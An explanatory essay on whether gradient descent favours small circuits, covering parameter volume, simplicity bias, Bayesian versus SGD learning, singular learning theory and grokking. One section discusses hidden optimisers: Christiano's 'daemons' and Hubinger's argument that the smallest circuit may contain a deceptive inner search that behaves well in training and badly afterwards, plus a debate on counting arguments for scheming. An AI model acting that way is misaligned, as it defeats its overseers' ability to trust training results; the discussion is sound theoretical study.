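# Small circuits, parameter volume and whether gradient descent learns several circuits or one

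## Circuits, parameters and the question of one or several

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training tunes these numbers until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Researchers sometimes find distinct mechanisms in trained networks, called circuits, that each do a recognisable part of the work. A network can often do the same task either with several small circuits whose outputs it adds together or with one larger circuit that does the whole task. Deep learning theorists do not yet know which arrangement training tends to produce, or why. The answer affects how well researchers should expect a network to handle new examples, and how far they can hope to understand its parts separately.

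According to a popular argument, training should find small circuits early because they occupy a large volume of parameter space. A small circuit constrains only a few parameters and leaves the rest free, so many parameter settings contain it. Each step of this argument needs its own evidence, and judging it requires some vocabulary from machine learning and the older theory of computation.

### From parameters to functions

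Write θ for the full list of parameters and f_θ for the function the network computes with them. The loss L(θ) is a number that measures how far the outputs fall from the right answers on the training data. Gradient descent starts from random parameters and repeats a single step,

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where ∇L(θ) is the slope of the loss in every parameter direction and η is a small step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the version in everyday use, estimates the slope from a random batch of examples at each step.

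Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, call the rule that takes θ to f_θ the parameter-function map. Many parameter settings give the same function. Swapping two neurons in one layer, together with their connections, does not change the output. A "dead" neuron, whose input never rises high enough to switch it on, can have any outgoing weights. The network then behaves like a smaller one without that neuron, as Zach Furman explains in the essay *Deep learning as program synthesis*.

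A function's prior probability is the chance that parameters drawn at random from the distribution used to start training will produce it. This equals the function's share of parameter-space volume. In small networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues found that these shares differ by many orders of magnitude and are much larger for simple functions. A rough calculation suggests why. If a circuit works whenever each of k parameters falls in a window covering a fraction q of its range, and no other parameters matter, its share of the volume is q^k. With q = 1/10, a circuit that constrains ten parameters has one ten-billionth of the volume, and one that constrains twelve has a hundredth of that. In a real network, the windows differ in width and the supposedly free parameters can interfere, so k is only a crude guide to volume.

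### Two meanings of "circuit"

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the mechanisms inside networks, defines a circuit as a set of components in a network's computational graph, and the connections that carry information between them, which jointly produce a behaviour. Researchers choose how fine the components are, from single neurons to much bigger units. In the volume argument, a circuit's size is the k of the calculation above, the number of parameters that must take particular values for the circuit to work.

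Computer scientists used the word "circuit" first. A Boolean circuit is a wiring diagram of logic gates (AND, OR and NOT) with no loops, and its size is its number of gates. *Boolean Circuit Complexity of Regular Languages* (2014) gives the standard definition of a function's circuit complexity, which is the size of the smallest circuit that computes it. Parity, also called XOR, is 1 when the number of ones among some chosen input bits is odd, and it has a small circuit. For a thousand bits, the circuit can combine the bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one bit remains. This takes ten layers and 999 two-bit operations, each built from a handful of gates.

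Most functions do not have small circuits. There are 2^n inputs of n bits, and so 2^(2^n) yes-or-no functions on them. Writing down a circuit of S gates takes on the order of S log S bits, which limits the number of such circuits. For the circuits to cover all the functions, S has to reach roughly 2^n/n, and a function picked at random almost certainly needs a circuit of about that size. Ren and Williams (2026), in *Near-Maximum Circuit Lower Bounds for Exponential Time with Merlin-Arthur Queries*, trace this counting argument to Claude Shannon in 1949.

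Program length is a different measure of simplicity, and a function with a very short program can still need a very large circuit. *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016) sketches an extreme case. A program lists every function on n bits and finds the smallest circuit for each by trying circuits in order of size. It then keeps the function whose smallest circuit is largest and answers from that function's table. The instructions fit on a page whatever n is, yet the function they compute has the highest circuit complexity possible. The program can be short because it can loop for an astronomical time, whereas a circuit has no loops and needs new gates for every repetition.

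Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne (2022), in *PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks*, turned cases of this kind into a theorem about learning. A learner that prefers short programs can need fewer examples than one that prefers small circuits, by a factor that grows at least as fast as 2^n/n. If the program must finish within about n^c steps, for some fixed c, the advantage Pinon et al. can derive from description length is at most of order n^c log² n, so the gap between programs and circuits comes mostly from running time.

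Plain networks, in which each layer runs once and no weights repeat, are more like circuits than programs. Pinon and colleagues show that the length of a function's description as a network grows in proportion to the length of its description as a Boolean circuit. People often compare deep learning to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that favours short programs. *deep learning is cheap solomonoff induction*, an edited discussion between Lucius Bushnaq, Kaarel Hänni and Dmitry Vaintrob, argues in a footnote that circuits are the better comparison because of this relationship between networks and circuits. A circuit prior gives more probability to functions with smaller circuits.

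### A learner that samples and a learner that travels

Bayesian learning starts from the prior and reweights each parameter setting by how well it fits the data. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes the simplest version, guess and check, which draws parameters at random and tests them on the training set until a network gets everything right. A function with prior probability p turns up after about 1/p draws on average. Only the volume of good settings matters, not whether they lie near one another or near any starting point.

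*Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (Vaintrob and Hänni, 2026) uses this idea to define a target's complexity as the negative logarithm, per neuron, of the probability that a random network comes within a given error of the target. Drawing random networks until one fits the data is infeasible in practice, so Bayesian learning serves mainly as a standard of comparison. Pakman and colleagues note that earlier guess-and-check experiments stopped at 32 training examples because the number of draws needed grows so quickly with more data.

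Gradient descent moves through parameter space in steps, using only the slope of the loss at its current position. It can learn a target if a path of loss-reducing steps leads there from a typical starting point and training can follow that path in practical time.

Bayesian learning and gradient descent can differ greatly on parity. Suppose a learner sees examples labelled with the parity of a hidden subset of n input bits. Vaintrob explains in *The subset parity learning problem* that a student who knows some linear algebra can recover the subset from about 2n examples, and that a small network can compute the parity. In a comment on *A circuit prior in NN-bayes*, a reader asked whether Bayesian networks could learn the parity of 1,000 bits. Hänni's short answer was "yes for bayesian learning, no for gradient descent".

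Partial progress does not show up in the loss. Two parities over different subsets agree on exactly half of all inputs, even when the subsets differ by one bit, so a guess that is right about 999 of the thousand bits scores no better than chance. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) similarly says that parity does not break down into simpler correlations that a network could learn along the way. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the impossibility proofs apply most cleanly to gradient descent on noisy averages, since individual examples carry exact information that averaging removes.

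Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, prove that when gradient descent fails, a bad local minimum need not be the cause. They study tree tensor networks, a simplified relative of neural networks that can still express parity, and show that under a condition on the size of the parameters every local minimum is a global one. The landscape can still have saddle points, where the gradient is zero but some nearby points have lower loss. For parity of n bits, the loss around the half-learned solution decreases only at order n/2 or higher in the step length. With 40 bits, a step of length 0.1 would change the loss by about 10^−20.

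### Several votes or one computation

Suppose a network has to decide from a photograph whether a packaged product is food, and half the products are. It could combine several weak rules based on the package's shape, its colours and whether it has a printed nutrition table. Or it could decode the barcode by finding the bars, converting their widths into digits and looking the number up.

A classifier of this sort combines the weak rules by adding their log odds, or logits, which multiplies the odds. In *logits log odds and loss for parallel circuits*, Vaintrob compares such rules to independent forecasters who pool their predictions. If each of three rules gives odds of 9 to 1 that the product is food, and their errors are independent, the combined odds are 729 to 1. Real clues overlap, so the true gain is smaller, and Vaintrob notes that networks only sometimes combine evidence this way.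 A network that does is a factorised solution, meaning it consists of several circuits that each lower the loss by themselves.

The barcode decoder is a single-circuit solution. It lowers the loss only once all its parts are in place. Even a perfect digit reader is useless without the table of product numbers, and vice versa.

An observer could tell these networks apart by removing a part, which researchers usually do by holding the part's output at a constant, such as zero or its average value. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calls this patching. Removing one rule from the voting network lowers the odds from 729:1 to 81:1, which is still good, while removing the digit reader from the barcode network reduces its performance to chance. The networks should also differ during training, with the voting network's loss falling in stages as each rule forms and the barcode network's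 loss staying flat before it drops.

Removing parts of a network can also give misleading results. If all three rules depend on one shared edge detector, deleting it breaks every rule, and the factorised network looks like a single circuit. If a network holds two complete barcode readers, deleting either may change almost nothing. In a third pattern, separate circuits each handle their own share of the inputs, as they would in a network that had memorised its examples. Deleting one then affects only the inputs it handled, so the damage from deleting several circuits adds up, whereas among voting circuits it multiplies.

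A network does not have to fit one description or the other. The 2023 essay *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* points out that once a network has several useful parallel circuits, another circuit can refine their outputs. After enough repetitions, the result may be a long sequential computation in which each circuit was useful when it was added, so depth alone does not make a solution a single circuit.

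### Three claims that need separate evidence

The volume argument bundles together claims about quite different things.

The *size claim* is that small circuits fill more of parameter space than large ones. It is about the architecture and the starting distribution, and researchers can test it on random networks without training them.

The *sampling claim* is that gradient descent is more likely to learn functions that fill more parameter volume, and that it learns a given function about as often as Bayesian learning would. Testing this means comparing how often the two methods learn the same function.

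The *factorisation claim* is that trained networks consist of separately useful circuits, and the test is to look inside them.

Parity shows that the size claim does not imply the sampling claim. A small circuit for parity exists and Bayesian learning finds it, but gradient descent does not. Researchers who work with volume tend to acknowledge this gap. Valle Pérez and colleagues explicitly assume that SGD samples the parameter settings with zero training error nearly uniformly, and Vaintrob and Hänni say they do not claim that arbitrary training algorithms reach the Bayesian answer. Parity is a worst case, and the sampling claim might hold well enough on ordinary data. Pakman and colleagues found that the advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrinks as the training set grows. In *deep learning is cheap solomonoff induction*, Hänni calls Bayesian learning and gradient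 descent completely different algorithms, while Bushnaq defends the Bayesian picture as a first approximation and accepts that what gradient descent can find matters a great deal.

The step from sampling to factorisation fails for a simpler reason, which is that volume depends on the total number of parameters a solution fixes, however they divide into circuits. Suppose a single circuit fixes fifteen parameters, while a pair of circuits fix ten each and together reach the same loss. At one chance in ten per parameter, the single circuit has 100,000 times the volume of the pair, so a network sampled by volume would contain the single circuit. Gradient descent may well learn the pair, because it can find one circuit's ten parameters and then the other's. On a task like that, a factorised network would be evidence against the sampling claim. When several small circuits fix fewer parameters in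 total than the single circuit, sampling by volume and gradient descent should produce the same network, and inspecting it cannot show whether volume or the training path was responsible.

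## Why simple functions take up more parameter space (2018–2021)

The claim that simple functions take up more parameter space resembles an older result in the theory of computation. Suppose a computer runs programs from a tape of exactly L bits and stops reading when it reaches an instruction to halt. A k-bit program leaves L − k bits unread. Those bits can take any values, so 2^(L−k) tapes run the same program. If the tape is filled by coin tosses, the computer runs that program with probability 2^(L−k)/2^L = 2^(−k), however long the tape is. A 20-bit program is about a thousand times as likely as a 30-bit one, only because it leaves ten more bits unread.

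A network also has a fixed length, its number of parameters, and a dead neuron is one of several kinds of padding. If a function needs three neurons and the layer has four, the spare neuron can have outgoing weights of zero and any incoming weights. Or it can copy the third neuron's incoming weights, and the two can split the third neuron's outgoing weights in any proportion. Either way, the spare neuron lets a continuous family of parameter settings compute the same function, whereas a function that needs all four neurons has no spare neuron to vary.

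The analogy is weakest for the spare parts. A computer that has halted ignores the rest of the tape, but a network has no halt instruction, and every neuron feeds into the output. Randomly drawn weights are almost never exactly zero, so a spare neuron adds noise unless it is dead, has small outgoing weights or happens to do something harmless. Each of these conditions removes some of the freedom in the weights that the padding argument relies on. The amount removed depends on the architecture, so researchers had to measure the bias towards simple functions.

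### A ceiling on the volume of complicated functions

Padding suggests that simple functions should have large volumes. The converse, that functions with large volumes should be simple, is easier to prove. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function, K(f), is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Suppose random parameters produce f with probability P(f). One can write a codebook that gives common functions short codewords and rare ones long codewords, and in an efficient codebook the codeword for f takes about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. A program can rebuild the whole codebook from a description of the network, then look up f from its codeword. Its length is log₂(1/P(f)) plus a constant c that is the same for every function. The shortest program for f can be no longer than this one, so

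K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + c, and therefore P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f)+c).

No algorithm can compute K, and the codebook proof assumes a finite list of parameter settings. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore worked with a looser version,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b),

in which K is now a measurable stand-in for the true complexity, and a and b depend on the network but not on the function. Two of them had already helped to show that the formula fits quite different systems, including the map from RNA sequences to the shapes they fold into.

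This formula is only an upper bound, so it rules out a complicated function with a large volume but allows a simple function with a tiny one. A model that could produce only constant functions would satisfy it, and so would a model that gave every function the same volume. Valle Pérez and colleagues say explicitly that the argument does not prove that any bias exists. They add that functions found by random sampling usually have volumes close to the bound, but a particular simple function that sampling never finds could still have a volume far below it.

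To look for a bias, the researchers used a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one yes-or-no output, for a total of about 2,000 parameters. The seven inputs have 128 possible combinations. A function assigns a zero or one to each combination, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The researchers drew up to 10^10 random parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared.

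They measured complexity with the Lempel-Ziv method, which is related to the compression used in ZIP files. It scans the column from one end to the other and adds a dictionary entry for each new pattern, so a column of coin tosses needs many more entries than one that alternates 0101…. Every function that appeared often had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, and the highest frequency at each level of complexity fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose, in line with the formula.

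The r-th most common function also had a probability of about 1/(89r). The 89 is the natural logarithm of 2^128, the number of possible functions, so this rule has no adjustable constant. If it holds for all 2^128 functions, the most common has a probability of about 1 per cent, and the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion samples can show only the top ten or so orders of magnitude, and the rest is extrapolation. Changing the distribution of the random weights made little difference to the curve, but going from two hidden layers to five or eight shifted it towards simpler functions.

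Large volume matters for generalisation because of a result called the PAC-Bayes theorem. Let P(U) be the probability that a random network labels all m training examples correctly. If training picks at random among the parameter settings that fit, then with probability at least 1 − δ the expected error ε on new examples satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated P(U) with a Gaussian process, a formula that describes random networks of infinite width. They sorted images of handwritten digits into two groups, 0–4 and 5–9, and trained a convolutional network on 10,000 of them. The theorem predicted an error of at most 13.4 per cent, and the measured error was 2.3 per cent. For photographs of objects, which are harder to classify, the upper limit was 48.5 per cent and the measured error was 32.0 per cent.

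The 13.4 per cent figure implies that P(U) is roughly 10^−620. Tossing a coin for each image would get all 10,000 labels right with probability 10^−3010, so a random network is far more likely to match all the true labels. When the researchers replaced a growing share of the true labels with random ones, P(U) fell by many orders of magnitude.

### A network simple enough for a proof

The codebook argument relies on the assumption that some functions have more volume than others. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) proved this for the perceptron, a network with no hidden layer, in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*. A perceptron adds up the weights of those of its n input bits that are on, and outputs 1 if the total is positive. Let T be the number of the 2^n possible inputs for which it outputs 1. If the weights are as likely to be negative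 as positive, every value of T from 0 to 2^n − 1 has probability exactly 2^(−n).

A perceptron with two inputs illustrates the proof. Its weights are drawn in two steps, first their sizes, say 3 and 1, and then their signs. With both weights positive, the perceptron outputs 1 for three of the four input combinations, since only the all-off combination gives a total of zero. With 3 and −1 it outputs 1 for two of them, with −3 and 1 for one, and with both negative for none. Each choice of signs gives a different T, and all four choices are equally likely. The proof shows that the same pattern holds for any number of inputs and any weight sizes.

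With seven inputs, then, one random perceptron in 128 answers 0 to everything. Another one in 128 answers 1 to exactly one input, but seven different functions do that and have to share the probability. Far more functions answer 1 to half the inputs, so each of them gets a much smaller share. Lopsided functions also have short formulas, because one can list the few exceptional inputs and join them with ORs. A random perceptron therefore leans towards simple functions, and in the limit of infinitely wide layers Mingard and colleagues proved that each added ReLU layer makes the lean towards lopsided functions stronger. (A ReLU neuron outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise.)

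Parity, however, outputs 1 on exactly half of all inputs, and a typical random function outputs 1 on about half. A bias towards lopsided outputs therefore cannot favour parity over a patternless function with the same balance, even though parity has a tiny circuit. Among perceptrons with the same T, the researchers often found that simpler functions were more common, but the strength of this effect depended on how they sampled the weights, and they had no theorem for it. The finding also does not cover parity, because a perceptron cannot compute it.

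### Whether training follows volume

Valle Pérez and colleagues first tested the sampling claim on their seven-bit network. They trained it on 118 of the 128 inputs, which left 2^10 = 1,024 functions that fitted the training data, and repeated the training many times with different starting points and training sets. The frequency with which training produced each function closely matched an estimate of its frequency under Bayesian learning.

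The agreement depended on the experimental setup. Ordinary SGD failed to fit the training data, so the researchers used Adam, a common variant that adapts its step sizes, and a version of SGD that concentrated on the examples the network was getting wrong. The agreement was also much worse when they assumed the random weights had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 10. They called the results promising and said the question needed much more work.

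In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021), Chris Mingard, Valle Pérez, Joar Skalse and Ard Louis tested whether SGD reaches functions with the same probabilities as Bayesian learning. According to *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, an outside summary of this research, the ideal experiment would compare SGD with guess and check, but the researchers had to approximate guess and check. They also had to retrain networks hundreds of thousands of times to see how often SGD reached each function, which kept the tasks small. Across several data sets and architectures, they found that the two methods gave similar probabilities to a first approximation. Mingard also wrote a popular account, *Neural networks are fundamentally (almost) Bayesian*.

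The "almost" is reasonable if the aim is to explain why networks generalise at all. Changes to the optimiser usually move test accuracy by a few percentage points, while an unbiased learner would do no better than chance. But these experiments identify a function by the labels it gives to a test set. A network with several small circuits and a network with a single large one can give identical labels, and the comparison would count them as the same. Even perfect agreement between SGD and Bayesian learning on this measure would therefore not test the factorisation claim.

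The group also could not rule out that some other shared property explained good generalisation, because every standard network they had tried was strongly biased towards simple functions. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025) describes a way to vary this bias. Networks with tanh neurons, whose output is an S-shaped curve, behave chaotically when their random weights are large, and their bias towards simple functions weakens. With ReLU neurons, the size of the weights makes almost no difference to the bias.

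The researchers trained ten-layer tanh networks on 64 of the 128 seven-bit inputs and tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, networks that started with small weights (a standard deviation of 1) generalised well, while those that started with large weights (a standard deviation of 8) did much worse, even though both fitted all the training data. Both did badly on very complicated targets.

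Even the large-weight networks had a strong bias toward simple functions by most standards, giving the simplest ones about 10^25 times the average probability. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so this bias was still too weak to offset the number of complicated functions. In the small-weight networks, the probability of each function roughly halves with each extra bit. The two effects cancel, so a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. If the probability fell even a little more slowly, most random networks would compute complicated functions.

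Changing the initial weights also changes where SGD starts, so the experiment does not fully isolate the prior. Mingard and colleagues partly addressed this by predicting the results without SGD. They multiplied the probability that a random network computes a function of a given complexity by the chance that a function of that complexity fits the training data. This reproduced the main trends in the trained networks at both weight sizes, which is hard to explain if the starting point mattered only because it changed the path of training.

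### Volume near a solution

In the seven-bit experiments, a function either matches another exactly or it does not. Most networks have continuous outputs, and then a single exact function usually fills no volume at all. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, instead considers all parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum. Call their volume V(ε). As ε shrinks,

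V(ε) ~ ε^λ,

apart from a possible logarithmic factor, and λ is the learning coefficient. For example, if L = w₁² + … + w_k² and the other parameters have no effect, the good settings fill a ball of radius √ε in k dimensions, so V(ε) is proportional to ε^(k/2) and λ = k/2.

Each parameter that matters in this ordinary way therefore adds one half to λ, which agrees with counting the parameters that a circuit fixes. A lower λ means more volume. When solutions fit equally well, Bayesian learning from n examples weights each by about n^(−λ). With 10,000 examples, one extra fixed parameter makes a solution about 100 times less likely.

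Counting each parameter as a half overstates λ when the loss is unusually flat. If the loss rises as w⁴ instead of w², w can reach ε^(1/4) before the loss exceeds ε, and the parameter adds only a quarter to λ. *Simple versus Short*, a note on this theory, describes a case in which the flatness comes from a program's tolerance of errors. A universal computer runs the program, and each time it reads a certain symbol, it misreads it with a small probability δ. If one misreading can spoil the output, the loss grows as δ². If the program still gives the right answer after any s misreadings, the loss grows at least as slowly as δ^(s+2), and the symbol adds at most 1/(s+2) to λ, which is a third when the program tolerates one misreading.

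If two programs have the same length and accuracy, Bayesian learning will therefore prefer the one that corrects its own errors. A program can do so by running a calculation three times and taking a majority vote, though this makes it slower. *Simple versus Short* suggests that the "backup heads" in language models, components that take over when others fail, may be a similar phenomenon, but leaves open whether training favours error correction. If it does, a network that computes something twice could have a larger volume than expected from its number of fixed parameters, and counting parameters would be an unreliable way to compare one circuit with several.

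Nor does a large volume near a solution have to mean that the function is simple. Skalse, who thinks singular learning theory cannot by itself explain generalisation, made this point with a model that outputs

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

The model produces x⁴ when θ₁ is close to 1 and the four products are close to zero, and a product is close to zero whenever any one of its factors is. It produces the constant function 1 only when five parameters multiply to 1. Given a single data point at x = 1, y = 1, the model favors x⁴ over the constant. Defenders of the theory replied that the example is artificial and that real networks have a different kind of redundancy, which varies from place to place in parameter space. Skalse agreed that larger volumes probably do correspond to simpler functions in neural networks. The example rules out deriving this from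 the geometry of volume alone, without using anything about how networks turn parameters into functions.

### Smallest circuits and hidden optimisers

Meanwhile, AI safety researchers had become interested in small circuits for a different reason. In *Open question*, a 2018 post, Paul Christiano imagined searching for an algorithm that had predicted well in the past and using it to make future predictions. The search might find what he called a "daemon", a system with its own goals that predicts well only while doing so serves them. Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit for a task could contain one.

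Short programs seem especially risky because a few lines of code can start an enormous search for ways to achieve some goal. In a circuit, every step of that search takes more gates. A system that behaves well during training and badly afterwards also needs gates to detect whether training is over, and a circuit that simply did the task could omit them. This gave some hope that the smallest circuit would contain no hidden optimiser.

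Evan Hubinger argued in 2019 that the smallest circuit for a task can be deceptive. His argument starts with a large family of tasks, such as "classify this image, given these training examples". A circuit that stores a separate solution for each task must grow with the family, while a learning algorithm needs about the same number of gates however many tasks there are. Beyond some point, the smallest circuit will therefore contain a learning algorithm, which searches for a good way to do whatever task it receives and then runs what it finds. If this inner search finds something deceptive for one of the tasks, the circuit is sometimes deceptive. The same circuit is also the smallest for a single combined task that begins by picking a member of the family at random, because a circuit's average score on the combined task equals its average over the family. Minimizing the size of the outer circuit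 does not make the inner search favor small circuits.

Other researchers noticed that the proof doesn't depend on what deception is. The same steps would work for any property that the inner search sometimes produces, so the argument depends on whether the smallest circuit does search. One critic doubted this, because pressure to save gates should also remove the search and leave only its results. Hubinger answered that storing results takes too many gates when the family is large enough, as with finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex function. It is hard to see how a circuit could store the answers for all such functions in fewer gates than a general method such as gradient descent would need.

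A later commenter found Hubinger's argument fairly convincing but asked whether the search for a small circuit can itself cause deception, or whether the deception always comes from some other search going on inside it. If the pressure for small circuits doesn't cause deception, designers might be able to apply it to the inner search too.

### Whether volume tracks circuit size

This debate was about the smallest possible circuit. It matters for neural networks only if training favours small circuits, and the simplicity-bias experiments don't establish that it does, because none of them measured circuit size. Valle Pérez and colleagues plotted probability against what they called Boolean complexity and found the two were related, but their measure is the length of a restricted kind of formula, a list of input patterns joined by ORs. Unlike a circuit, such a formula can't compute an intermediate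 result once and reuse it.

Some functions, such as parity, are among the simplest by circuit size but among the most complicated by the number of patterns needed to describe them. A circuit can compute the parity of seven bits with six XOR operations. A list needs 64 patterns, each specifying all seven bits, and no seven-bit function needs more. Parity is also maximally complicated on another of the researchers' measures, the fraction of inputs for which flipping a single bit can change the answer. Their measures agree well on most functions that random networks produce, so a correlation between volume and any one measure is little evidence of which kind of simplicity volume tracks.

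Critics were the first to raise this point about program length. In the comments on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, a reader objected that Lempel-Ziv complexity captures only some ways of compressing a function, and that describing the results in terms of Kolmogorov complexity was misleading. Mingard agreed that Kolmogorov complexity was not the best measure. He explained that it was used because it appears in the theoretical bound, and that the formula had then turned out to work for several other measures.

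Another reader of the same post calculated exact volumes for a perceptron with two inputs, whose two weights and threshold are drawn uniformly from a range centred on zero. The function that always outputs 1 takes up 13/48 of the volume, OR 2/48 and AND 1/48. OR and AND each take one gate, but OR has twice the volume. The function that copies its first input also has 2/48, although copying takes no gates. The constant functions have by far the largest volumes, as a simplicity bias would suggest, but among the other functions, the number of gates predicts volume poorly. A network this small may not be representative, since Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the bias changes when hidden layers are added.

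In an online discussion of the Oxford group's work, a sceptic objected that the codebook theorem allows simple functions to have small volumes, and that nobody had given an argument that volume corresponds to circuit complexity. The sceptic doubted that volume corresponds even to the number of neurons in the smallest network that computes the function, because random weights are unlikely to switch off all the extra neurons in a larger network.

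Skalse argued informally for the link between simplicity and parameter volume in both directions. If many parameter settings give the same function, most of the parameters must be redundant, so the function has a short description. If hardly any do, every parameter is needed, and listing them all may be one of the shortest descriptions. The second half is weaker, because a function might need every parameter of a particular network and still have a short description in another form, such as a program that repeats a loop a billion times.

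Skalse acknowledged two exceptions, copying a string of bits from input to output and recognising palindromes. A fully connected network trained to copy odd numbers does not reliably copy even ones. He offered them as functions with short programs but small volumes. They also have very small circuits, so they count against a simple link between volume and Boolean circuit size too. Copying needs no gates, and checking a palindrome takes one comparison for each pair of bits.

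They fit better with the other sense of circuit size, the number of parameters that must take particular values. Copying n bits requires each output to respond to one input and ignore the other n − 1, which constrains on the order of n² weights in a fully connected layer. Where a circuit designer would leave out a wire, training has to keep a weight small. Architectures with fewer connections have fewer such weights, so the same function can have quite different volumes in two networks.

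In his later criticism of singular learning theory, Skalse wrote that he expected fully connected networks to favour functions with low Boolean circuit complexity, or something very close to it, but he presented this as a conjecture worth checking. The experiments had shown a bias towards simple functions under many measures of complexity, but had not established which measure the networks minimise.

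*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) attacked the argument that advanced AI systems will probably scheme against people because a schemer can have so many different goals. In the discussion that followed, one of the two authors raised a more sweeping objection, rejecting circuit priors as well. The author argued that deep learning never searches over programs or circuits of different lengths. It adjusts the parameters of one arithmetic circuit whose structure, size and running time stay fixed, so theories about a preference for short programs, fast programs or small circuits do not apply to it. An opponent replied that those theories could trivially be restricted to algorithms of a fixed size. The author could not see how, and asked for an example.

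In the padded-tape example, every tape has the same length, but short programs are still more common than long ones because they leave more of the tape unread. Similarly, a network of fixed size can contain a small circuit along with parameters that hardly matter, and adjusting all the network's parameters can favour small circuits without changing its size. A theorem about circuits of varying length still does not automatically carry over to such a network, so the objection is partly right. Someone has to show that the unused part of the network interferes so little that it behaves like unread tape, and theorists began to prove such results for circuit size only in 2024.

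## Grokking and the competition between circuits (2022–2023)

The experiments on volume compared finished networks, but in early 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues described one kind of solution replacing another during a single training run. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on modular arithmetic. Adding modulo 113, for instance, works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 113² = 12,769 such sums, and a network trains on only some of them. The networks soon got all their training examples right but failed on the rest. Much later, with no change to the data or the settings, their accuracy on unseen examples climbed to nearly 100 per cent. Power and colleagues called this grokking.

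Grokking seemed to show a network consolidating many memorising circuits into a general one. A network can memorise sums with lookup circuits, each of which recognises one pair of numbers and produces the stored answer. Each lookup fixes few parameters and lowers the loss by itself, so gradient descent can find it easily, but memorising thousands of examples takes thousands of lookups. A circuit that can really add fixes more parameters than any one lookup but far fewer than all of them together. The lookups should therefore come first in training, while the adding circuit should have a larger volume than the full set of lookups. It remained unclear whether the lookups turn into the general circuit or are replaced by it, and whether the general circuit is really a single circuit.

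### Merging or replacing

Pope (2022), in *Hypothesis*, proposed that the small circuits merge. Each training example moves the parameters towards circuits that get that example right. A lookup for one pair is strengthened only when that pair comes up, and the other examples gradually weaken it. A circuit that handles two pairs is strengthened twice as often. Pope compared two hypothetical attention heads (transformer components that pick out parts of the input), each recognising one pair, with a single head that recognises either pair. Both arrangements only memorise, but the single head gets more training examples right, so training should eventually favour it.

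After many rounds of this, the merged circuits would start to work on unseen examples. In multiplication modulo p, for example, a circuit that multiplies x by y is right whenever the product is below p, and one that also subtracts p is right when the product lies between p and 2p. A later circuit could replace all such circuits by working out how many multiples of p to subtract. Pope suspected that spikes in the training loss marked these mergers. Random batches and weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, would help by weakening the lookups.

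Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, had already given a rival account that involves no merging. In his account, a memorising function is complicated, so training gets it only to, say, 95 per cent confidence in the right answers. The parameters then change more or less at random until they reach the general function, which is simpler, so training can quickly raise its confidence to 99 per cent.

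Pope objected that the switch was slow. In the original plot, test accuracy began to rise near step 30,000 and levelled off near step 800,000, and only the logarithmic axis made this look sudden. In a replication, test loss began to fall thousands of steps before training loss did. Shah answered that even a single circuit would grow slowly at this stage, because a network that has memorised its examples has very small gradients. He accepted that his account did not predict the early fall in test loss.

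If small gradients were the only obstacle, raising the learning rate once grokking had begun should speed it up in proportion, and Shah suggested trying this. Tom Lieberum tested it on modular addition. A hundredfold increase ruined the accuracy, but a tenfold increase shortened the grokking stage from about 1,700 steps to 150. Shah considered this fairly strong evidence for his view, but further runs undermined it. In Pope's own test, a tenfold increase prevented the network from ever generalising fully, while a fiftyfold increase helped. Lieberum found that no increase worked when the task was combining permutations of five objects. On modular division, a fivefold increase worked well from the start of training but destroyed the network's progress when introduced midway. Shah gave up the prediction. Its failure did little to support Pope's account, since Pope had said that faster convergence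 would support neither side.

Shah thought that most networks probably learn by Pope's process, and that this would explain why their loss usually falls smoothly. Grokking would then be an exception, limited to tasks with nothing useful to learn between memorising the examples and knowing the whole rule.

Another objection drew on the way metals crystallise. A piece of metal usually consists of many small crystals, called grains. A single large crystal would have less energy, yet the grains can stay separate over geological time because an atom needs energy to leave one grain before it can join another. Similarly, removing a lookup that still contributes to right answers raises the loss. The objector also pointed out that chip engineers cannot turn a simple multiplier into one that uses a cleverer algorithm by changing one connection at a time, because the designs in between do not multiply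 correctly.

Pope's defender replied that a network has too many parameters for the loss to rise in every direction at once, so at least one direction should weaken the lookups while strengthening the general circuit. For example, if circuits A and B both give the right answer, the network can output aA + (1 − a)B and slide a from 1 to 0 without making a mistake. The objector pointed out that B must already exist for this to work, so this is pruning rather than merging. Training also makes parameters depend on one another, so the slopes in different directions can't be treated as independent. The defender agreed that two complete multiplication circuits were unlikely to form side by side.

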